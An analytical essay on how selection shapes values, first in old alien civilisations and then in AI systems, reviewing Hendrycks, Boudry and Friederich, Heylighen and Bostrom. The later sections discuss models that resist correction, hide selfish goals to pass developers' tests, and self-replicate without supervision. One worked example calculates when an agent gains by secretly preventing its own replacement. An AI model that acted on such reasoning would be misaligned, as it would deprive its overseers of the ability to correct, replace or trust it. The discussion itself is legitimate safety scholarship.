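The anthropologist Jerome Barkow and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about this in a 2014 debate over whether humans should send messages to extraterrestrials. In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, Barkow argues that humans could communicate only with a species that has advanced technology, and that a solitary species would be very unlikely to accumulate the knowledge this requires. He infers that any such species must be social and cooperative, with some form of culture.

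Barkow then considers what might have made them so. One possibility is mate choice. Humans tend to prefer intelligent and skilled partners, so ancestors who learned readily from others would have had more surviving children. Aliens with a similar history might try to impress us with works of art. Another possibility is predation, including killing between groups. Early human groups probably killed members of rival groups who cooperated badly, which may explain how quickly people divide into insiders and outsiders. Barkow admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, since he infers the history from the trait. If the aliens' ancestors had competed with a second intelligent species instead, they might be automatically hostile to all others and regard peace with them as insane.

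Humans want more for their own children than for other people's, and once farming and herding gave them goods to pass on, great inequality followed. A species whose young hatch alone and never know their parents could not develop hereditary ranks.

Barkow also describes how a learned rule could become part of a species' biology. If an ancient society allowed only conformists to breed, its members would eventually learn the expected behaviour almost automatically and need no police. He calls this the genetic assimilation of culture. By domesticating itself, the society would have turned a transmitted norm into something close to an evolved drive.

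Hanson replied in Cato Unbound, the online journal that hosted the debate, that this might describe aliens a thousand years more advanced than humans. He thought a lead of a million or a billion years was far more likely, and that over such periods selection in later environments would matter more than the environment in which the species first evolved. He expected old aliens to be patient, selfish about their "key units of reproduction", and wary of dangers that threaten all of them at once. The unit could be a family, a company or a program, so aliens might be selfless within it and selfish towards everyone else.

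The wariness follows from how lineages end. Suppose disasters kill a tenth of a lineage's members in every generation. The survivors can make up the loss by having more children. If each generation instead has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that kills all of them, the average loss is the same, but the lineage has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a hundred generations.

Hanson expected old aliens to work out in detail what humans could eventually do to help or hurt them and to act accordingly, rather than being friendly or hostile by nature.

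In *Evolution Won't Go Away*, Barkow argued that selection pressure, rather than time, changes a species. Sharks have existed for 450 million years. Humans and chimpanzees separated some five to seven million years ago and still share the same basic emotions. A species with advanced technology can adapt its environment to itself, so the environment no longer forces it to change. It could deliberately alter its own psychology, but Barkow asked why parents would want children who would be alien to them. He also denied that old species must be wise, since ancient xenophobes might instead have become very efficient at extermination.

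Barkow is right that time alone changes nothing, and Hanson's forecast fails if values stop affecting how many successors anyone has. But technology does not obviously stop values from mattering in this way. Where nearly every child survives, the number of children people have depends mostly on how many they want, so selection on their wants may even become stronger. This selection does not require anyone to choose a new psychology. If most parents want children like themselves and a few families are slightly keener to have many, those families will make up a growing share of each generation. Barkow's xenophobes are a harder case for Hanson. Hostility to strangers does no harm in a species that never meets any, so selection could leave it in place for a very long time.

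### Knowingly valuing descendants

Hanson gave a fuller version of his argument in 2021, in *On Evolved Values*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection favours creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants in the long run.
2. If creatures act on beliefs and values, selection favours those who act as though they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where their ancestors lived.
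3. Humans have so far managed this through a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand.
4. In varied and changing environments, creatures who know that they want descendants can better work out how to have them.
5. With enough further selection, our descendants will therefore know that they simply value having more descendants.

Contraception makes the fourth step plausible. The desire for sex reliably led to children before contraception, but now it often does not. Someone who wanted descendants for their own sake would still try to have them. The fifth step is less secure, because a strong, unreflective wish to raise children would also lead people to have them despite contraception. Whether the abstract value prevails depends on how often circumstances change so that simpler desires no longer lead to descendants.

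Hanson applies the argument to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and to communities that reproduce as units. He also tries to account for culture. If our descendants live among mobs that punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour those who please the mob, but they will please it as a means to having more descendants. Learned habits may also spread in a package with physical traits, and he thinks the whole package must then favour its own reproduction. In his example, a person's actions make the colour purple more common. If purple does not help to reproduce the other traits that led the person to promote it, those traits may decline, and eventually purple will decline with them.

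This reply underestimates norms that spread horizontally. An order of celibate teachers would leave no descendants, but it could last as long as it recruited other people's children. If resistance to recruitment were heritable, selection would favour families whose children resisted, but the order could change its teaching within a generation. A reader of Hanson's post made a related objection, that human culture has varied more widely than human genes and changed much faster than evolution can explain.

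Hanson allows some exceptions. A civilisation could stop evolution or greatly slow it. He thinks this would take a strong civilisation-wide government, would work only until expansionist aliens arrived, and might leave the civilisation slowly rotting. There may also be several stable arrangements, and in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction happens to serve other values too, but he thinks such an arrangement may be hard to preserve. People can also decide not to care about winning at evolution. He replies only that people like them will then make up a declining share of the future.

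### A small advantage over many generations

Even a tiny difference in reproduction has large effects over the lifetime of an old civilisation. Suppose that 1 per cent of a large population belongs to a lineage whose members value descendants slightly more than other people do. For every 1,000 successors that a group of other people leaves, a group of the same size from this lineage leaves 1,001. If p₀ is the lineage's share at the start and p is its share after t generations, then

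p / (1 − p) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × 1.001^t

For the lineage to grow from 1 to 99 per cent, its ratio to everyone else must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.001 generations, or about 9,200. If a generation lasts 30 years, that is roughly 276,000 years, well within the periods Hanson has in mind. With generations of 1,000 years, it is about nine million years.

The values have to be heritable, and the result is very sensitive to how reliably children keep them. Suppose that some of the lineage's children adopt everyone else's values and nobody moves the other way. If one child in 2,000 leaves, the lineage never grows beyond about half the population. If one in 1,000 leaves, the loss cancels the advantage and the lineage does not spread at all. Human children abandon their parents' values far more often than that. Converts from outside may replace them, but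 then the outcome depends on which values attract more converts, which may have little to do with births. Conformist transmission would further hinder a lineage that starts at 1 per cent of the population, since its children would be especially likely to copy the majority.

The advantage also has to last. If it disappears after 1,000 generations, perhaps because large families have become expensive, the lineage's share will have grown only from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. If it keeps reversing, so that large families do well in one era and badly in the next, the share may end up about the same as at the start.

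The calculation also assumes that nobody coordinates to prevent the change. If a government ensured that every family left the same number of successors, the lineage would stay at 1 per cent. If it removed only nine-tenths of the advantage, the lineage would still take over, but in about 92,000 generations. In Cato Unbound, Hanson argued that anything less than complete control creates a new environment for selection. A world government controlled by a majority of voters, for example, would favour creatures good at winning majorities. He accepted that a group that took complete control early in its history might keep its early values forever, but he expected a species to evolve a good deal before it could coordinate so well.

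### Which civilisations humans would meet

Wanting descendants is not enough to make a civilisation settle other stars. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) bases its case for expansion on the history of life on Earth. Species, cultures and organisations have tended to move into unoccupied territory when they could, and where the territory had useful resources, selection has often favoured behaviour that encouraged colonisation. The paper adds that individual motives are mostly irrelevant to this. A civilisation might expand because its members want room for their children, its companies want minerals, or its religion commands it.

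"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts unless another such civilisation displaces it. The paper concedes that each civilisation may have only a tiny chance of becoming grabby, but the few that do could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

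If 999 of 1,000 civilisations stayed in their home planetary systems and the other settled a million systems, the one expansionist civilisation would hold 99.9 per cent of the inhabited systems. An explorer who came upon inhabited systems at random would almost always meet expansionists, and any aliens who came to Earth would have to belong to a civilisation that travels. This is an observer-selection effect, in which the way we come to observe something determines which examples we see. If the first aliens that humans met valued expansion, humans would therefore learn little about what most civilisations value.

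Hanson and colleagues also offer evidence that grabby civilisations exist. If advanced life depends on n improbable steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Most advanced life should then appear late, around stars that last much longer than the Sun, and humans look surprisingly early. Grabby civilisations would explain this, because a species like ours would have to arise before they took control of its region. On this model, they now control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to two billion years. Quiet civilisations might still be far more numerous. By the paper's middle estimate, they would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. The argument depends on advanced life requiring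 improbable steps and on planets around long-lived stars being habitable.

The first alien civilisation we detect from a distance, rather than meet, may be one that failed to survive. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, expects it to be unusually conspicuous, and quite possibly unstable or near its end. He compares it to giant stars, which make up fewer than 1 per cent of all stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye, because they are so bright. In Kipping's simple model, if civilisations as a whole are conspicuous for only a millionth of the time, the conspicuous ones still make up most detections as long as they are then more than 10,000 times brighter than the quiet ones. He notes that humanity could shine most brightly by fighting a global nuclear war.

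Some writers think that expansion is almost unavoidable because preventing it would require everyone to agree not to expand. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) argues that if a civilisation already filled a galaxy and had self-replicating spacecraft, the mildest preference for going further at any one of its 100 billion solar systems would be enough to spread it beyond that galaxy. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, likewise argues that one bad actor could ruin any agreement on restraint, and that nobody could prevent such an actor from appearing. He contrasts this with the view of Carl Sagan and William Newman, who expected intelligent species to limit their own growth and try to destroy any species that did not.

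But a single decision only starts an expansion, which continues only if the colonies found colonies of their own. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a model by Geoffrey Landis in which colonies can differ culturally and travel between stars is limited in distance. If too few colonies decide to continue expanding, many regions can stay empty.

### Surviving without expanding

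In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) doubts that advanced civilisations would build empires. He argues that living things fill every available niche because of natural selection, and that neither life nor intelligence requires them to do so. Beings who had replaced their biology with machines would have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect, so they would lose the biological motives for expansion. Cultural evolution would take over, and Ćirković, following the historian of science Steven Dick, suggests that its main driving force is preserving and improving knowledge. A civilisation devoted to efficient computation would have reason to stay compact, since signals take longer to cross a larger one.

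Losing genes would not end selection, though, because Lewontin's conditions require neither genes nor scarcity. Ćirković himself expects such beings to be able to copy their minds using few resources. If some minds made slightly more copies than others, and the copies inherited the tendency, their share would grow as in the calculation above, but probably over far fewer years, because a program does not need decades to mature. A compact civilisation would have to limit which minds could multiply. Ćirković suggests that advanced civilisations would willingly limit their expansion and that efficient neighbours might contain would-be empires, but both would require lasting control, which Hanson thinks is difficult.

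Ćirković also points out that astronomers have found no civilisation that has taken over a galaxy. Hanson and colleagues explain this differently. If grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, they arrive soon after they become visible, so they already occupy most of the places from which one could see them. We would also expect an empty sky if there were no other civilisations, so an empty sky is weak evidence of what they value.

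Ivliev reports Sergey Popov's more recent argument that civilisations may leave more of their decisions to AI, and that rational AI might reject large-scale expansion if the main motives for it were prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that some expansion would still make sense as insurance against disaster. His reply resembles instrumental convergence, applied to whole civilisations.

Selection might even favour species that stay at home. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) considers whether conspicuous species attract predators from other planets. If they do, the survivors would be those that nobody had noticed, including some that had hidden deliberately and some that had lacked the initiative to leave home. Kent acknowledges that a predator that seizes a conspicuous planet may reveal itself to others, so fear of being next could deter attacks. He also notes that a quiet species might destroy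 noisy neighbours before they drew attention to the area. If he is right, survival and expansion can conflict. He nevertheless guesses that any species with significant resources has probably kept "a powerful urge to live and to multiply".

### The case for convergence on cooperation

Selection could also make old civilisations more cooperative. Barkow argues that they would need cooperation to develop advanced technology. They would then have weapons capable of destroying them, and those that could not settle their internal disputes might not survive long enough to become old. But both arguments concern cooperation within a civilisation, and a species whose members are peaceful with one another could still treat every other species as prey.

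An informal online essay, *Alien Axiology*, extends the argument to relations between species. A species that dominates weaker ones must expect a stronger one to arrive some day and do the same to it, so it does better not to abuse its power. This works only if the stronger species knows how the other has treated the weak and rewards restraint. Otherwise, restraint gains the species nothing and may have left it with fewer resources for defence. The essay also assumes that in an infinite universe somebody more intelligent always exists, but a stronger species is a threat only if it can reach the weaker one.

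Cooperation between equals is easier to explain. When two civilisations expect to deal with each other for a long time and each could survive a betrayal, an attacker would lose all the future benefits of peace. Hanson's patient aliens would value those benefits highly. But if a first strike would eliminate the other side, the attacker need not fear retaliation, and a patient civilisation may even have more reason to strike before the other side grows stronger. Hanson's forecast therefore allows for a stable peace among powerful civilisations that leaves weak ones unprotected. Kent accepts that consensus and enforcement might have produced a better arrangement, but thinks the last few thousand years on Earth give reason to doubt it.

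### Taught expansion and taught restraint

Culture could support either policy. Ivliev cites the Russian writer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who believed that the value of life itself created a duty to spread life and intelligence through the cosmos. A civilisation whose schools taught this could expand without any inherited urge to do so. It might also expand without conquering anyone. Ivliev expects expansion to use small machines that preserve knowledge and biological information. He estimates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross 100 light years in about 10,000 years.

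Restraint can be a learned duty too. Ćirković argues that colonists could not leave alien biospheres intact, and that destroying them would be hard to justify if survival did not require it. He notes that NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a remote chance of contaminating a possible ecosystem on Jupiter's moon Europa. People at NASA had learned to think that such life would matter, rather than inheriting a specific concern for microbes on Europa.

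Distance would make restraint harder to maintain. Settlements 100 light years apart would need two centuries to exchange a question and an answer, so their teachings would probably diverge. Only settlements that kept teaching expansion would found new ones, so people at the frontier would tend to hold the norm even if most older settlements had dropped it. This would be a case of cultural group selection. If children from the frontier lost interest in new worlds when raised by families in older settlements, that would suggest the frontier's drive to expand was taught rather than inherited.

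## Arguments over whether artificial agents would acquire survival drives

The selection arguments about old civilisations start from beings whose ancestors competed to reproduce. Artificial agents have no such ancestors, so some researchers conclude that they would have no urge to survive or dominate. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich cite a 2019 article by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun as an example. There are two main replies. One is that natural selection will act on AI systems too, as companies copy some and abandon others. The other is that a capable agent would try to survive whatever its history, because it can rarely achieve a goal once it is switched off.

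### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the most developed version of the first reply. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition weakens human control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

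Hendrycks's first premise requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. He expects many different AI agents, because armies, companies and individuals will want different things from them. He expects new systems to resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing models and reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. He also expects people to copy some systems more than others, and compares this to web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with one built on the same technology as Chrome, so the successful browser's features spread even though browsers don't reproduce.

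Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, which does not mention genes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has, w is its number of successors, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors. A bar marks an average. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and the second covers changes during inheritance.

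Suppose that a fifth of all models resist correction by their operators. Companies build an average of 1.2 successors from each of these and 1 from each of the others, perhaps because resistant models finish more jobs. The share of resistant models then rises from 20 to about 23 per cent in one generation. But if developers retrain the successors and remove the trait from a quarter of those that would have inherited it, the share falls to about 17 per cent. The Price equation holds in both cases. Hendrycks's first premise is therefore easy to accept, but it is no reason to expect selfish systems rather than obedient ones, because the outcome depends on which traits people copy and which they can train away.

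### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks supports the second premise with an imagined future in which companies give AI agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies tell their agents only to avoid getting caught. Those agents have more options and usually do better, so rivals must adopt the looser rule or lose business. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first, then less often as months pass without a mistake, until the agents make important decisions almost alone. Once AI systems also design their successors, people have even less influence over the next generation.

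His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up understanding for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, developed its own chess strategy by playing against itself. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted. These cases show that developers will deploy systems they do not fully understand, but not that they have lost control over which systems to keep, as the second premise requires.

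For the third premise, Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one that a company has come to depend on in its daily operations. The company is more likely to keep the second. He then argues that the mechanisms that make animals and people help one another would not extend to humans in their dealings with AI. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and humans might have little to offer far more capable machines. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. AI systems that share most of their code would be closely related to one another but not to humans. Selection among groups favours cooperation within a group, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members.

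He also doubts that very intelligent machines would become moral by reasoning. They would have to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the machines would have to act on them. A machine that concluded it should maximise the pleasure of all sentient beings might replace people with something that needed less space and energy.

The argument is weaker than it looks because Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to do so. By this standard, a program that puts a clerk out of work by taking over the job has often behaved selfishly, and so has a chatbot that people refuse to delete because it pleads with them, even if it has no wish to continue. Selection for such traits could do great harm, but it need not produce a motive. Hendrycks himself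 says that selfishness does not always involve self-preservation, since an agent might sacrifice itself for others like it, as a worker bee does when it stings an intruder.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but think the conditions cover processes too varied to support a prediction. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a way in which a population can be more or less like the standard examples of natural selection. The dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes usually have small effects on success, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck.

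Animals that inherit many small random changes from their parents are near one corner of this space. An empire that grows by taking from its neighbours is further away, since it has no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also further away, because they copy themselves but do not vary.

AI systems differ from the standard cases of evolution. Developers borrow ideas from rival companies, so a model's ancestry looks more like a net than a tree. They also make large changes on purpose, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small modifications. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose among the results with some idea of what they want. Even if every change to a model were random, people could still decide which changes to keep.

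Some of these differences support the case against Hendrycks less than others. Borrowing between lineages can slow the spread of a whole package of traits, but it can also carry a single harmful trait into models that would never have developed it, as when bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance. Large deliberate changes may also move a population towards a dangerous trait faster than small ones would. The case therefore rests mainly on the difference in selectors.

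### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich use domestic animals to show what selectors can do. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by that definition, since most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing and kept obedient ones, and experimenters have bred foxes for tameness. The dogs varied, inherited traits and reproduced unequally, but selection favored the meek ones.

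Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he moves from a broad definition of natural selection to a narrow one, "blind and unguided" selection, without showing that AI systems undergo the narrow kind. Hendrycks shows that selection in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, will act on AI systems. But his evidence that selection tends to produce selfish creatures comes from parasites, lions and cuckoos, which nobody bred.

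Hendrycks had rejected the distinction in an appendix. He argued that people who seem to be in charge often have little choice, because a company that selects against profitable traits will lose to one that does not. He saw no point in calling the process artificial if competition determines what developers select.

This reply answers the charge of ambiguity, but it makes his conclusion depend on which traits competition rewards. A breeder who must sell guide dogs to stay in business is under strong pressure to breed gentle ones. Hendrycks would have to show that customers and governments will prefer AI systems with selfish traits, or will fail to notice those traits. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Some breeders wanted dogs that would fight, and armies may well want AI systems that are dangerous to others.

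Darwin's account of breeding also makes the analogy less reassuring. As *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* explains, he distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders intend to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they prize most. He thought unconscious selection also produced great changes. A population can therefore be fully under human control and still acquire traits nobody planned. Millions of people choosing the chatbot they like best are closer to unconscious selectors than to methodical breeders.

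### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich next argue that market competition need not spoil deliberate selection. They cite aviation and nuclear energy, two dangerous technologies that became safer while companies and states competed over them. Passengers want safe flights, so airlines have advertised their safety records and investigated accidents thoroughly. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, and the security failures it revealed led to expensive settlements that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

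Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from reactors and aircraft. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than the inside of a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. In their view, ignorance of a system's inner workings makes selection clumsy but does not make it favour selfishness.

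That seems right, but the comparison shows only that competition can improve safety under certain conditions. A plane crash is obvious, it kills the airline's own customers, and investigators can usually find its cause. An AI system that deceives a third party for its owner's benefit may do so unnoticed, and the owner may be pleased with the results. Unlike an aircraft or a reactor, an AI system may also change its behaviour when it is inspected.

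### Could a capable system feign docility?

An AI system that understood how its developers choose among models might behave well only until it passed their tests. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection and agree that a selfish agent with such understanding would try to subvert its own domestication. But they reply that a system would hide its motives in this way only if it were already selfish, so the objection may assume what Hendrycks has to prove. They add that, for the process to be Darwinian, models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

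The charge of circularity fails. Natural selection explains why a variant spreads or disappears, not why it first appears, so a defender of Hendrycks can suppose that a few models acquire selfish motives by accident in training and then ask how testing affects them. A system can also have a reason to deceive its developers without being selfish. Boudry and Friederich call an AI agent selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals. A model whose only unconditional goal was to protect forests would not be selfish in this sense, but it might hide that goal from developers who planned to retrain it, because a retrained model would protect fewer forests.

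Their point about gradual change is stronger, as a simple case shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models, of which 880 are docile, 100 are openly selfish, and 20 are selfish but hide it. Its tests reject 95 per cent of the openly selfish models and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the docile ones. They also reject 5 per cent of the hidden selfish models, which look just like the docile ones. The survivors are 836 docile models, 5 openly selfish ones and 19 hidden ones. About four-fifths of the remaining selfish models are now deceptive, compared with a sixth before the tests, so the problem is harder to see. But there are still 44 docile models for every hidden one, because hiding only lets a selfish model pass the tests as often as a docile one does.

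For hidden selfishness to spread, it must also help models succeed at something that developers reward. Hendrycks gives the example of agents that avoid nothing except getting caught, and so can take profitable opportunities that honest agents refuse. The objection therefore depends on his claims about competition. A single deceptive model could also cause a catastrophe without spreading. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but set the case aside because natural selection would not be the cause.

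Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that rare catastrophic failures are hard to find even without deception, because developers judge complex systems mainly by their outward behaviour. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the failure, but ten million uses would produce about 100 disasters. Dog breeders have the same problem, but the damage a single dog can do is limited.

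### Systems that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without any human control, varied, and competed for money and computing power over many generations, they would probably come to strive for survival and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and consider it a grave danger. They illustrate it with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners program it to build their successors.

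*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. The two sides therefore agree about what unsupervised evolution would do to AI systems, but disagree about how likely it is and how safe the breeder scenarios would be.

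Boudry and Friederich also suggest that escaped systems might not evolve blindly, because highly intelligent machines could plan their own development and would seem to have little reason to rely on slow, wasteful trial and error. But planning by each machine does not prevent selection among them. As with Hanson's civilisations, machines whose successors made more copies of themselves would spread, unless all the machines agreed on limits and enforced them.

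### Inherent values and acquired preferences

Selection is one difference between animals and language models, and self-maintenance is another. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, begins with the fact that an organism must constantly rebuild its own parts to stay alive, which requires taking in food or sunlight and getting rid of waste. Heylighen argues that some things are therefore good or bad for an organism in a way that nothing is good or bad for a river. Unlike a river in a drought, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water.

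Natural selection gave organisms internal guides to what keeps them alive. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these guides "vicarious selectors" because they do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do later. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. People have many of these guides, from pain and thirst to curiosity and a sense of fairness, and they often conflict.

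A language model has no comparable needs. Staff and equipment manage its data centre's electricity and heat, and if the power fails, the model does nothing to restore it. It produces answers for people rather than maintaining itself. Heylighen concludes that such models have "acquired preferences" and not "inherent values". They learn from human writing and feedback which answers people consider good, and apply those standards when a prompt calls for them. He sees nothing in the way developers train or select these models that would give them a desire for power.

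This is a good reason to think that language models lack the kind of survival drive animals have, but not that they couldn't acquire a preference for survival from the text they learn from. Heylighen expects models to pick up conventional morality because most authors accept it. For example, a model is far more likely to complete "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong" than with "OK". By the same argument, a model is likely to learn that a threatened being is allowed to protect itself, and it may apply this when it is threatened itself.

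Heylighen could reply that such a preference would be shallow. He thinks a model's values do not persist outside its interactions with users, so a wish to survive might appear in one conversation and be absent from the next. The difference between a passing wish and a lasting one matters less if a company keeps the same agent working on one project for months. His account also concentrates on how models predict text, but developers now reward models for completing tasks as well, and he notes that systems trained by reward sometimes score well without doing what their designers wanted.

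### Survival as a means

The second reply to Zador and LeCun is that an AI system could acquire a survival drive without inheriting it or being taught it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that AI systems would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly designed them otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea, known as instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paperclips are each more likely to succeed if they keep running, gain resources, and remove obstacles.

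Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which eventually uses the whole Earth as raw material, including the people who built it. Without the orthogonality thesis, one might hope that a very intelligent machine would recognise that paperclips do not matter much.

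"Drive" is a misleading word for the motive Omohundro describes, because the motive's strength depends on circumstances. Suppose an agent has to keep a warehouse stocked for a year. It has a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will replace it with a system that has only a 30 per cent chance of success. If the agent does not interfere, the overall chance of success is 78 per cent. Now suppose it could secretly prevent its replacement, but would certainly be replaced if the operators found out. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, resisting raises the overall chance of success to 84 per cent. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, resisting lowers it to 72 per cent, and the agent does better to leave the decision to the operators. If the new system would do the job equally well, the agent has no reason to resist.

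An agent that valued survival only as a means of doing its work would let its operators switch it off once the work was done or a capable replacement was ready. An agent with an evolved drive, like an animal's fear of death, would still want to continue. Researchers can in principle look for this difference in experiments where they threaten to shut down models.

One objection is that the argument applies only to agents that pursue a goal consistently over time and can foresee that losing power would prevent them from achieving it. A program that answers one question and stops has little reason to preserve itself. Omohundro's qualification also matters, since designers might give an agent goals that include accepting correction. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents for long projects, which makes the conditions more likely to hold in future but does not show that they hold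 for every capable system.

Hendrycks, who shares the worry about power-seeking machines, objects that Bostrom's example ignores competition. A machine built to maximize paperclips would do badly in a world full of other AI systems that didn't waste effort on such a goal. He also points out that an agent may spread better by giving resources to others like it, as animals do with their offspring, than by gathering power for itself. He therefore prefers to speak of "fitness convergence", the idea that systems will over time come to share whatever traits help them spread, which may or may not include seeking power. But this claim is about which traits last in a population, so it doesn't rule out that one powerful agent with a bad goal could do harm before its rivals caught up.

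### The frame problem

Heylighen's objection is more radical, because he thinks the agent Bostrom describes could not work. He relies on the frame problem, which he takes to mean that no agent can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. There are too many possibilities even in tasks much more limited than the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

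According to Heylighen, organisms cope because their values tell them what to pay attention to, and language models cope because they have learned from people which next steps are plausible. In both cases knowledge and values come together, so he concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. A language model asked to design a very efficient paperclip factory would not propose using human bodies, because nothing it had learned would make that plausible. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack this guidance. To eliminate every obstacle, it would have to consider an endless list of threats, such as termites, rust, earthquakes and software bugs, along with every interaction between its remedies.

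This is a fair criticism of anyone who imagines a machine calculating the best possible plan for the universe. But as an argument against instrumental convergence, it would also imply that AlphaZero can't play chess well. AlphaZero cannot examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet it plays far better than any person. It has only one goal, and by playing against itself it learned which positions were promising, so it can judge what is relevant to that goal without human values and without considering every possibility. AlphaZero therefore shows that having one fixed goal does not by itself make an agent helpless. It does not prove that a single-minded agent could manage the real world, which is much larger and less orderly than chess.

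An agent can also notice an obvious obstacle without listing every other one. The warehouse agent needs only to realise that its operators are about to replace it. Heylighen shows that no agent could remove every possible obstacle, but resisting shutdown is a much smaller task.

Heylighen's argument about orthogonality proves less than he claims. Bostrom claims only that intelligence and bad goals could go together, not that they usually would. Heylighen gives a plausible reason why a model that learns from human writing would tend to learn human values along with facts. But a model could know what people value without being moved by it, just as a successful swindler knows what honest people expect. Further training could also change a model's aims while leaving most of its knowledge in place, and Heylighen allows that "some misguided company" might train one to maximise a single measure.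 He thinks this would make the model less creative and less intelligent. It would then be less dangerous than Bostrom supposes, but not necessarily harmless.

Like Boudry and Friederich, Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that people select for their ability to grow and reproduce independently. Such agents could evolve inherent values and compete with humans for electricity. He advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.

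### Copying, inheritance and reward in 2025 and 2026

All of these writers therefore treat control over copying as decisive. Boudry and Friederich write in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* that humans fully control which AI systems developers build, approve and release. GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, did not produce its successor by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. Heylighen was still describing a similar arrangement in August 2026, with AI systems selected for their usefulness to people. But this control is divided among many people. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, strangers can copy and alter it for purposes the company would have rejected. Humans still control reproduction, but no single person or institution can end a lineage.

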